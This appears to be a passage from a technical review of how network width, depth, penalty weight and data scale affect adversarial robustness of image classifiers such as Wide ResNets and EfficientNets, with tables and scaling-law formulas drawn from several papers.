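The best weight β rose from 9 to 12 to 18 as the width factor k rose from 1 to 5 to 10. Using the narrowest network's best β of 9 for all three makes the networks with k = 5 and k = 10 look about equally robust, at 55.34% and 55.29%. When each network uses its own best β, the wider one leads by 0.82 points. Reusing one β hides little of the benefit of widening from k = 1 to k = 5, which is at least 6.6 points at every β in the table.

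Part of the 0.82 points may come from picking the best of six results, and Wu and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set. At k = 5, every weight from 9 to 21 gives a result within 0.3 points of the best, so 12 is only a rough estimate of the best weight.

At k = 10, raising β from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy by 2.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.69. A fairer test of width compares networks with nearly the same clean accuracy. In the full results, clean accuracy is 82.77% with k = 5 and β = 9, and 82.81% with k = 10 and β = 15. The wider network's robust accuracy is 0.6 points higher.

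The evidence is weaker for standard adversarial training. A weight β above 1 puts extra emphasis on the attacked image. At β = 2, for example, the loss is twice the attacked loss minus the clean loss. The network with k = 10 was 0.7 to 1.1 points less robust than the one with k = 5 at β = 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. It was more robust only at β = 2, with 55.78% against 54.10%.

That single result looks odd. Between β = 1.75 and β = 2 at k = 10, clean accuracy fell by 0.11 points and stability rose by 0.04, yet robust accuracy rose by 2.13. This is possible only if the share of images that are both wrong and unstable nearly doubled, from 2.5% to 4.7%. At the other weights, that share was between 2.5% and 3.2%, so the entry may be a mistake. Without it, this experiment does not show that k = 10 beats k = 5 under the standard loss, although Rice and colleagues did find a gain from width with that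 loss when they compared k = 10 with k = 20.

### Setting the weight automatically

Six training runs per width are costly, so Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization. It assumes that the best ratio between the clean loss and the penalty is about the same at every width, even though the best β is not. One first tunes β on a thin network and records this ratio, ζ, once training has converged. While the wide network trains, each batch updates the weight:

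$$\beta_t = \max\Big(\beta_{t-1} + 0.1\,\big(\zeta - L_{\text{clean}}/L_{\text{penalty}}\big),\; 0\Big)$$

In their example, a network with k = 0.5 gave β = 6 and ζ = 30. If the wide network's ratio on a batch is 25, β rises by 0.1 × (30 − 25) = 0.5. A wide network tends to have a lower clean loss and a higher penalty. Both lower the ratio, so the rule raises β.

| Network | β fixed at 6 | Best of six weights | Automatic weight | GPU hours, six weights / automatic |
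|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 47.81% | 48.01% (β = 9) | 48.06% (β = 9.12) | 72 / 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | 54.45% | 55.61% (β = 12) | 55.62% (β = 14.37) | 120 / 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | 54.18% | 56.43% (β = 18) | 56.46% (β = 16.43) | 192 / 50 |

The automatic rule matched the search at every width and took about a quarter of the time for the widest network. The rule's time includes 18 hours spent tuning the thin network.

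Under AutoAttack, their WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model of the same size. The 1.65-point difference isn't due to β alone, because the older figure comes from the AutoAttack leaderboard and their own training uses a different learning-rate schedule, designed to limit robust overfitting. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the rule gave 60.02% on a WRN-28-10, against 59.53% for the earlier method that introduced those images. Doubling the width to WRN-28-20 raised the result to 61.84%. They report no WRN-28-20 result with a fixed β, so the 1.8-point gain shows that width helps when β adapts, but not how much worse a fixed β would have done.

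### Results that depend on the attack, dataset or recipe

Wu and colleagues also tested their networks against C&W, FAB and Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the change in robust accuracy from k = 5 to k = 10, first with both networks at β = 6 and then with each at its best β out of 6, 12 and 18.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, β = 6 | CIFAR-10, best β | CIFAR-100, β = 6 | CIFAR-100, best β |
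|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | −0.27 | +0.73 | −0.25 | +1.41 |
| C&W | +0.88 | +1.29 | +0.73 | +2.00 |
| FAB | +0.55 | +1.51 | +0.99 | +1.70 |
| Square | +0.85 | +1.16 | +0.34 | +1.57 |

Extra width lowered robust accuracy only under PGD. Under the other three attacks, the wider network was more accurate at β = 6, and a larger weight increased its lead. FAB gave the lowest accuracy for each of these networks. Measured by FAB, the gain from width at the default weight was about one third of the gain at the larger weight on CIFAR-10, and about three fifths on CIFAR-100.

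Whether raising β helps also depends on the network. In DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, the growth rate sets the width. With a growth rate of 64, raising β from 6 to 12 increased accuracy under PGD by only 0.3 points. Raising it further to 18 lowered accuracy under Square Attack by two points.

The best β also depends on the training recipe. With adversarial weight perturbation, the weight-shifting step that DAJAT also uses, a WRN-34-10 reached 59.01% under PGD at β = 6, 59.34% at 12 and 58.72% at 18. Raising β from 6 to 12 gained 0.3 points, which may be noise, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. Tripling the default β therefore suits WRN-34-10 under plain TRADES, but this stronger recipe did better with a smaller value.

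Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and double-width ResNet-50s trained with one-step attacks on ImageNet. The wider network had higher clean accuracy and lower stability, as on CIFAR-10, but they did not vary β in the ImageNet experiments.

### Later evidence on width and the penalty weight

*Benefits of Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks* (2022) controlled for the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability by tuning the TRADES weight separately for Wide ResNets of different sizes until all had about the same clean accuracy. At a given depth, the wider network was then more robust under PGD-20.

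Large networks also seem to benefit more from a separate penalty. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studied adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained networks on a new task. The advantage of TRADES, which uses such a penalty, over standard adversarial training grew with network size. The advantage was largest in convolutional and hybrid architectures and absent on average in purely attention-based ones, so the pattern may not carry over to transformers.

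The default weight is nevertheless still in use. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, sets β = 6 in all its TRADES experiments, following the original recommendation for CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues found a WRN-28-10 only slightly more robust than a ResNet-18 under TRADES. They varied the activation's curvature in that comparison, so it can't show how much a larger β would have improved the wider network's robustness.

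Tuning β by PGD alone is risky when β is small. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) trained networks with different seeds and counted the runs in which accuracy under PGD-10 exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points, a sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-100 this happened in all ten runs at β = 1, in seven of ten at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10 it happened in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at 3 or 6. Wu and colleagues only tried β values of 6 or higher, so this problem probably did not affect their results. It could easily affect a search for the best β on a narrow network, where smaller values do better.

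There is less evidence that width itself makes overfitting worse. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained small MNIST networks on only 1,000 images and found that widening them did not greatly increase the gap between training and test accuracy. Early stopping still matters for networks with more capacity, though, and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion theoretically in the infinite-width limit.

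None of these studies repeated the full grid of widths and weights under AutoAttack, or extended it beyond k = 10 with a fixed-weight control. They also scale every stage by the same width factor. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that more parameters do not necessarily improve robustness. *GRAPE* (2026), which adds capacity to a small network while it trains, likewise argues that capacity has more than one dimension.

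## At equal cost, is it better to add depth or width?

At equal cost, adding depth usually raises robust accuracy more than adding width, up to a limit. Which stage gets the extra blocks or channels seems to matter even more. In a standard Wide ResNet the last stage holds about three quarters of the parameters, yet several teams have improved robustness by shrinking it.

Depth has an advantage from the start because it is cheap: doubling the width costs as much as quadrupling the number of blocks.

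### Twelve uniform networks

Gowal and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of four depths and three widths on CIFAR-10, with standard adversarial training and PGD-10. Within each network, every stage had the same number of blocks and the same widening factor. The table gives robust accuracy under their combined attack suite, first without extra data and then with 500,000 extra images.

| Depth | Width factor 10 | Width factor 15 | Width factor 20 |
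|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The cleanest comparison is between WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, which both took about five hours to train. Their parameter counts (147 and 146 million) and multiply-adds per image (21.3 and 20.9 billion), calculated from the layer sizes, are also nearly the same. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was more robust by 0.96 points without extra data and by 0.66 points with it. Clean accuracy was almost the same.

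The two gaps are about three and two times the noise that Gowal and colleagues measured between single runs, so the advantage is probably real. But this comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the grid is irregular elsewhere. At depth 34, for example, robust accuracy without extra data didn't change between width factors 10 and 15, then rose by 1.8 points at 20.

Averages over the grid are less sensitive to a single lucky run. Without extra data, going from 28 to 46 layers raised average robust accuracy by 1.2 points and multiplied the compute by 1.8, while going from width factor 10 to 20 raised it by 1.3 points and multiplied the compute by four. Depth therefore added about 1.4 points per doubling of compute, and width about 0.65. With extra data, the gains per doubling were 1.15 points for depth and 0.9 for width, so the advantage of depth was smaller.

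### Shrinking the last stage

Huang and colleagues varied the depth of each stage of WRN-34-10 independently. The original network has five blocks in each of its three stages, and they trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. They kept the width factor at 10, used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested with PGD-20.

Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It reached about 54% robust accuracy, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

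That network has half the parameters of WRN-34-10 but, judging by its layer sizes, needs about 14% more compute. This is because a block uses about the same number of FLOPs in every stage, and the network has 17 blocks while WRN-34-10 has 15.

Huang and colleagues also varied the depth of one stage at a time, keeping the other two at five blocks. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Cutting a stage's width factor from 10 to 4 likewise lowered robust accuracy in either of the first two stages and raised it in the last. The network with width factors 10, 10 and 4 was at least as robust as the best network from the depth search. It has 17 million parameters and needs about 28% less compute than WRN-34-10.

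The last stage is still necessary. A network without it scored two points lower than WRN-34-10, and cutting the stage's width factor from 4 to 2 also hurt performance. A network whose last stage had one block and a width factor of 2 was only as robust as WRN-34-10, although it had 70% fewer parameters.

To explain the pattern, they measured how much the network's output changes, relative to the size of the perturbation, when PGD-20 attacks an image. Shrinking the last stage reduced this sensitivity, and more predictions survived the attack. Shrinking the first stage made that stage less sensitive but not the whole network, and it lowered clean accuracy. They suggest the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. The measurements fit this explanation, but they come from the same networks whose robustness they are meant to explain, so they don't show whether lower sensitivity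 caused the robustness or the reverse.

Huang and colleagues then doubled the three width factors to 20, 20 and 8 and called the result WRN-34-R. They compared it with a uniform WRN-34-12, which has nearly the same number of parameters. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R was ahead by 0.9 points with standard adversarial training, 1.6 with TRADES and 0.6 with 500,000 extra images.

Although WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 are matched on parameters, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* lists 19.1 billion FLOPs for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12. The paper also trains WRN-46-14, a uniform network that uses about as many FLOPs as WRN-34-R. All three networks used the same TRADES recipe, and the accuracies are averages over three runs.

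| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% | 26.28% |

At equal FLOPs rather than equal parameters, WRN-34-R loses half of its advantage on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100. Shrinking the last stage saves a lot of memory, but it helps much less for a given amount of training compute than for a given number of parameters.

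The same change helped other architectures a little. With its last stage cut to 40% of its width, VGG-11, a convolutional network without residual connections, gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack with 37% fewer parameters. DenseNet-121 gained 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues also report a gain for a network found by automated search, but its AutoAttack and C&W figures are identical to the modified DenseNet's, which looks like a copying error.

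### A rule for scaling depth and width together

Huang and colleagues tried combining their best depth settings with their best width settings. None of the 25 combinations was more robust than the network with width factors 10, 10 and 4, and the researchers gave up on finding a joint rule. But the combinations weren't a very good test of the trade-off between depth and width, because most of them reduced both the depth and the width of the last stage, and all of them kept the first two stages at full width.

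*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* ran larger searches, training 343 networks with 2 to 11 blocks per stage and 512 networks with width factors of 4 to 20 per stage. All used CIFAR-10 and a 100-epoch TRADES recipe. Neither the total number of blocks nor the total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy, which varied widely among networks that used the same amount of compute.

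They then grouped the networks by total depth or total width and looked at how the most robust ones in each group distributed it across the three stages. The best ratio was about 2:2:1 for blocks and 2:2.5:1 for width factors. The worst networks put most of their blocks or channels in the last stage.

With the distribution across stages settled, only the balance between depth and width was left. The researchers measured it with the depth share

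$$\text{depth share} = \frac{D}{D + W}$$

where D is the total number of blocks in the three stages and W is the sum of their width factors. They held FLOPs fixed and varied the share from 0.3 to about 0.95. Robust accuracy rose steadily until the share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. Depth is better than width only up to that point.

The standard networks have a depth share far below 0.7. WRN-28-10 has four blocks and a width factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so its depth share is 12/(12 + 30) = 0.29. For WRN-70-16 it is 33/(33 + 48) = 0.41. The 0.7 value is meaningful only within this family, because the depth share adds blocks to width factors, and a width factor of 1 means 16 channels only by convention.

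To apply the rule, one picks a compute budget and finds the total depth and total width that meet it with a depth share of 0.7. For a budget of 5 billion FLOPs, the totals are 35 blocks and a summed width factor of 15, which give a depth share of 35/(35 + 15) = 0.70. Splitting 35 blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 gives 14, 14 and 7. Splitting 15 in the ratio 2:2.5:1 gives 5.5, 6.8 and 2.7, which the researchers rounded to 5, 7 and 3. Because cost grows with depth times width squared, doubling both totals multiplies the cost by eight. Their largest network, at 40 billion FLOPs, therefore has about twice the depth and width, with 68 blocks and a summed width factor of 30.

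### The smallest rescaled network against WRN-70-16

The 5-billion-FLOP network, WRN-A1, is about as deep as WRN-70-16, with 35 blocks against 33, but its stages have 80, 224 and 192 channels where WRN-70-16 has 256, 512 and 1,024. Its last stage is narrower than its second, whereas most convolutional networks double the number of channels at each stage. Based on the layer sizes, WRN-A1 uses 62% of its compute in the second stage and 6% in the last, while a uniform network uses about a third in each stage.

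| Network | Blocks per stage | Width factors | Parameters | FLOPs | Depth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 10, 10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 0.29 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11, 11, 11 | 16, 16, 16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 0.41 |
| WRN-A1 | 14, 14, 7 | 5, 7, 3 | about 19 million | about 5 billion | 0.70 |

WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16, though probably by a small margin, with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the FLOPs. It was reportedly about as robust as WRN-34-R, which reached 53.23% under AutoAttack, while WRN-70-16 reached 52.80%. That would also put WRN-A1 about a point and a half ahead of WRN-28-10 (51.66%), which uses the same compute. The reported gain from rescaling Wide ResNets was about two points over the whole range of sizes.

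This result also explains why removing channels from the early stages hurt Huang and colleagues' networks. They narrowed those stages without adding depth, so the networks lost capacity. WRN-A1's first stage, by contrast, is half as wide as WRN-28-10's but has 14 blocks instead of 4.

The training recipe may have favoured the narrow networks. All of these networks used TRADES with a penalty weight of 6, which Wu and colleagues had found too low for wide networks. Raising it to 18 increased the accuracy of their WRN-34-10 under PGD-20 by more than two points, as much as the benefit claimed for rescaling. A weight of 6 should suit WRN-A1, which has no width factor above 7, better than WRN-70-16, which is even wider than WRN-34-10. The weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ was also lower than the 5×10⁻⁴ that worked best for Pang and colleagues.

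Some evidence suggests that a stronger training recipe narrows the gap. Under the basic recipe, the largest network that combines the scaling rule with a redesigned residual block led the wide WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points. Under a 400-epoch recipe with weight averaging and stronger data augmentation, it led another team's WRN-70-16 by 1.0 point, though the two teams used different training code.

These doubts apply less to the comparison of WRN-46-15 with WRN-28-20, because Gowal and colleagues used standard adversarial training with the higher weight decay. Both networks are very wide, however, with depth shares of 0.32 and 0.17. The result therefore shows that adding depth helps when the depth share is low, but not which share is best.

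### Depth and width on ImageNet

The rule with three stages doesn't apply directly to ImageNet, where most residual networks have four. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for one that would work with any number of stages. They defined a width-to-depth ratio for a network with n stages:

$$\text{WD ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{c_1}{b_1} + \frac{c_2}{b_2} + \dots + \frac{c_{n-1}}{b_{n-1}}\right)$$

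Here cᵢ is the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage i, not a width factor, and bᵢ is the number of blocks in that stage. The ratio excludes the last stage because earlier work had shown that this stage should be small. ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, with 64, 128 and 256 channels, so its ratio is (21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3 = 32.

Peng and colleagues randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, aiming for about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50. They trained the networks on ImageNet with one-step attacks. Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 both fell as the ratio of width to depth rose, but when the ratio was close to zero, training became unstable and robustness suffered. Among the best 10% of networks at each of three perturbation limits, the ranges of ratios overlapped from 7.5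 to 13.5.

They then rebuilt ResNet-50 with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels, for a ratio of 9.0. Accuracy under PGD-10 at a limit of 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 33.87%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Each figure averages three training runs, and the spread in accuracy under attack was at most 0.15 points, so the 3.3-point gain is not noise. Replacing ReLU with SiLU later in the same sequence of changes added about as much.

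Peng and colleagues give both networks about 26 million parameters, but with ResNet-50's type of block, the stated widths would produce only about 8 million. Either the blocks differ from ResNet-50's in some other way, in which case some of the 3.3 points may come from that difference, or the widths are on a different scale, in which case the rebuilt network's ratio may not be 9.0.

Their range can be compared with the depth share by converting the Wide ResNets' width factors to channels.

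| Network | Depth share | WD ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 0.17 | 120 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-46-15 | 0.32 | 51 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.41 | 35 |
| WRN-106-8 | 0.68 | 11 |
| WRN-A1 | 0.70 | 11 |

WRN-A1 and the three larger networks built by the same rule, with ratios of about 11 to 12, fall in the middle of the range that Peng and colleagues found on ImageNet. The two searches used different images, losses and attack steps, and one covered networks with three stages while the other covered three to six. Their agreement is the best evidence that the preference for deep, narrow networks isn't specific to one recipe. WRN-106-8 is also in the range. Uesato and colleagues tried it in 2019, before either rule existed, and Gowal and colleagues mention that it improved robustness.

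In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (2020), Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille scaled an ImageNet ResNet to 638 layers, more than four times the depth of ResNet-152. Gowal and colleagues describe this as the most systematic study of depth at the time and list it among the results in which larger networks were more robust. It supports adding depth when compute is available. It doesn't show whether depth or width is the better use of a fixed compute budget, because a network that keeps its width and gains hundreds of layers also needs many times more compute.

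Ordinary ResNets move in the direction Peng and colleagues recommend as they get deeper. ResNet-152 has the same widths as ResNet-50 but 3, 8 and 36 blocks in its first three stages, which lowers the width-to-depth ratio from 32 to 14.8, just outside the preferred range. In the ImageNet experiments of Xie, Tan and colleagues, the ReLU version of ResNet-152 was 6.4 points more robust than ResNet-50 under PGD-200. That gain may come partly from its better proportions and partly from its larger size, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

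The recommendations differ mainly in how much to change the network and what to hold fixed. Gowal and colleagues recommend larger networks and say that deeper ones can do better with the same number of parameters. Huang and colleagues recommend shrinking the last stage and leaving the others unchanged. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* and Peng and colleagues both recommend making the whole network deeper and narrower, and both found that too much depth does harm.

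### Why size helps but predicts little

Mądry, Gowal and others found that larger networks are more robust, while the searches over stages, which covered a different set of networks, found almost no correlation between size and robustness.

Larger networks do better when their proportions stay the same. Gowal and colleagues' uniform networks gained 2.4 points between WRN-28-10 and WRN-46-20, which has seven times the parameters. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, the accuracy of uniform networks under AutoAttack rose from 51.66% at 5.2 billion FLOPs to 52.80% at 38.8 billion. Huang and colleagues took their network with width factors 10, 10 and 4 and scaled it up and down in fixed proportion. Its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 50.90% at 1 million parameters to 54.99% at 17 million, but only to 55.35% at 68 million.

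Beyond a moderate size, a severalfold increase in compute raises robust accuracy by one or two points, while changing the network's proportions at a constant size can change it by about six. A search that tries every combination of stages includes good and bad proportions at every size, so the differences between proportions hide the effect of size.

Counting parameters makes the correlation look even weaker, because most parameters are in the last stage, where they help least. In Huang and colleagues' depth search, only networks with nine blocks in the last stage, the maximum allowed, could exceed 80 million parameters, so the largest networks were also some of the worst proportioned. FLOPs avoid this bias, but they still count a block in the last stage the same as one in the second, even though the second-stage block improves robustness more.

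With more compute, it is therefore better to choose the network's proportions first and then scale the whole network. Enlarging a uniform Wide ResNet also works, but a third of the added compute goes to the last stage.

FLOPs are also only an approximate measure of cost. A processor can compute the channels of one layer in parallel, but it has to finish each layer before starting the next. A deep, narrow network may therefore take longer to train than a wide, shallow one with the same FLOPs. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 took about equally long on Gowal and colleagues' hardware, but their depths differ much less than those of WRN-A1 and WRN-28-10.

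### What was tested only on small images

The grid of twelve uniform networks, the 125 depth settings, the searches over 343 and 512 networks and the search for the best depth share all used CIFAR-10, so the ratios 2:2:1 and 2:2.5:1 and the depth share of 0.7 come entirely from images of 32×32 pixels. In the original work, the finished networks with these proportions also did better than Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, but they had the redesigned block as well.

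In one ImageNet test, Huang and colleagues cut the last stage of a ResNet-50 to 40% of its width, enlarged the whole network until it had as many parameters as before, and trained it with one-step attacks. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 30.48% to 31.14%. The 0.7-point gain is larger than the run-to-run spread that Peng and colleagues measured for the same architecture with similar training, but much smaller than the gain they got by changing depth and width in all stages.

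Peng and colleagues searched directly on ImageNet, but only near 26 million parameters and with one-step training, which they chose because of the dataset's size. They also built networks of up to 104 million parameters for ImageNet and 267 million for CIFAR, which were more robust than standard networks of similar size. But these networks also had a different first layer, extra modules that reweight the channels, and SiLU in place of ReLU, so it is unclear how much their proportions contributed. None of these teams varied depth and width at equal compute in large ImageNet networks trained with multi-step attacks, the setting closest to how the most robust ImageNet models are now trained.

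## Do clean and robust accuracy grow at the same rate as networks grow?

Enlarging an adversarially trained network usually raises clean and robust accuracy by a similar number of percentage points, with robust accuracy often gaining slightly more. But robust accuracy starts much lower, so an equal gain removes a smaller share of its errors, and by that measure clean accuracy improves faster. The size of the training set also matters. In one ImageNet experiment, a very large network gained almost no robust accuracy over a smaller one until the training set grew too.

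### Deeper and wider ResNets, and larger images

Xie and colleagues enlarged a ResNet-50 with SiLU in three ways: more layers, wider convolutions and larger input images. They used the same one-step ImageNet training and PGD-200 test as in their activation experiments.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) | Gain over ResNet-50, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 42.3% | |
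| ResNet-101 | 72.9% | 45.5% | +3.2 / +3.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 73.9% | 46.0% | +4.2 / +3.7 |
| ResNeXt-50-32x4d | 71.2% | 42.5% | +1.5 / +0.2 |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d | 73.6% | 45.1% | +3.9 / +2.8 |
| ResNet-50, 299-pixel images | 70.9% | 43.8% | +1.2 / +1.5 |
| ResNet-50, 380-pixel images | 71.6% | 44.1% | +1.9 / +1.8 |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d, 380-pixel images | 78.2% | 51.2% | +8.5 / +8.9 |

At first, adding depth raised clean and robust accuracy by 3.2 points each. Going from 101 to 152 layers raised clean accuracy by only 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 0.5.

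Extra width helped clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. ResNeXt-50-32x4d has twice as many channels as ResNet-50 in its 3×3 convolutions but splits them into 32 groups, so the two networks have about the same number of parameters. Its robust accuracy was barely different from ResNet-50's. The much larger ResNeXt-50-32x8d also gained more clean than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues had found that width mainly improves clean accuracy unless the penalty weight is also raised.

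Robustness rose by 1.8 points when image size increased from 224 to 380 pixels, although researchers had expected it to fall because an attacker can change 2.9 times as many pixels. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger images strengthen the training attacks, which raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and also increase the network's capacity, which raises both.

In adversarially trained EfficientNets, robust accuracy grew more than clean accuracy. This family of networks scales depth, width and image size together in proportions chosen with an automated search. From the smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, to the much larger B7, clean accuracy rose 14.7 points, from 65.1% to 79.8%, and accuracy under the PGD-200 attack rose 19.4 points, from 37.6% to 57.0%. B0 still classified 58% of its correctly classified images correctly under attack, compared with 71% for B7. The still larger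 EfficientNet-L1 added 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.0 point of robust accuracy.

B0 has lower clean and robust accuracy than ResNet-50. Robust accuracy may have grown so fast in this family because B0, its smallest member, has too little capacity for adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues found with small networks on MNIST.

### How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

A ResNet-50 reached 76.8% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 69.7% with adversarial training and SiLU, a loss of 7.1 points. For EfficientNet-L1 the figures were 84.1% and 82.2%, a loss of 1.9 points. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that large networks lose much less clean accuracy when trained to be robust.

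The two networks differ in training recipe as well as size. EfficientNet-L1 was trained with lower weight decay, stronger data augmentation, dropout, weight averaging and 200 epochs instead of 100. The recipe alone raised its clean accuracy after adversarial training from 80.5% to 82.2% and its robust accuracy from 58.0% to 58.6%. Without the recipe, the loss would have been 3.6 points if the recipe had helped only the adversarially trained network, but it presumably helped the ordinary one too, so the true figure is probably lower. Either way, the loss is smaller than ResNet-50's, but nobody trained a ResNet-50 with the better recipe to measure how much of the improvement came from size.

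### Smaller gains on CIFAR-10

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* measured clean and robust accuracy for uniform Wide ResNets trained for 100 epochs with TRADES. From WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, clean accuracy rose from 84.62% to 85.51% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.66% to 52.80%. These are averages over three runs with a spread of at most 0.3 points, so both gains are probably real. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 0.63 points and robust accuracy by 0.86, but clean accuracy varied by up to 0.6 points between runs, so its gain could be due to chance.

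Better-proportioned networks gained more accuracy from the same increase in compute. The paper's own family of networks combines its rule for dividing depth and width with a redesigned block. From the smallest network in the family to the largest, clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.9. On CIFAR-100, both rose by 2.3 points.

Both families used a penalty weight of 6, which Wu and colleagues found too low for wide networks. The ratio between the two gains therefore partly reflects a penalty weight that was not tuned for each network size.

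### Accuracy against training compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They varied the loss, the activation (ReLU or GELU), the number of attack steps and the length of training, and added a million synthetic images in some runs. They then sorted the runs into 19 groups by training compute, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each group and fitted a power law:

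$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01 ≈ 1.007, so a network at 55% gains about 0.4 percentage points. The exponent is rounded to two decimals, so the true gain could be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this slow growth with ordinary training, where earlier studies found that accuracy rises much faster with compute. But clean accuracy in adversarially trained networks can grow even more slowly. Compute rises 7.5-fold from one end of the uniform Wide ResNet family above to the other, and the same formula gives an exponent of about 0.011 for accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.005 for clean accuracy. Robust accuracy grew about twice as fast in relative terms, because a one-point gain is a larger fraction of 52% robust accuracy than of 85% clean accuracy.

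The power law also combines the effects of network size, attack steps and training length, since all three add compute. To separate them, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a second model to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings. Synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters mattered most. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference without synthetic data, but they mattered less with it, and network size mattered more.

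One of their results shows how fragile such comparisons are. They repeated a published recipe for WRN-70-16 and got 59.92% under AutoAttack instead of the reported 63.58%, despite carefully checking their code and settings. This unexplained difference of 3.7 points is more than three times the gain from replacing WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16 under basic TRADES.

### A scaling law for network size and data

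Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) modelled network size and data separately in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using SiLU, TRADES and PGD-10. They nearly always used each image only once per network.

They produced images of seven different qualities and measured quality by FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and 0 means that the statistics match. Their fitted law for the test loss is

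$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Poorer images raise the floor and shrink the second term, so there is less to gain from adding more of them.

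A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

This accuracy is usually about one point above the AutoAttack figure. For a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65 (the best in the study), the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to a loss of 0.733, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70.8%. Doubling the parameters adds 0.7 points of accuracy, while doubling the images adds 1.2.

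Training compute is about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images, so a 1% increase in either uses the same amount of extra compute. The constant covers the ten attack steps and the weight update, which together take as much compute as 27 forward passes per image. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in images would reduce it equally. At that point, the best network size grows as compute^0.49 and the best number of images as compute^0.51. With ten times the budget, the best network is therefore about three times as large and is trained on about three times as many images.

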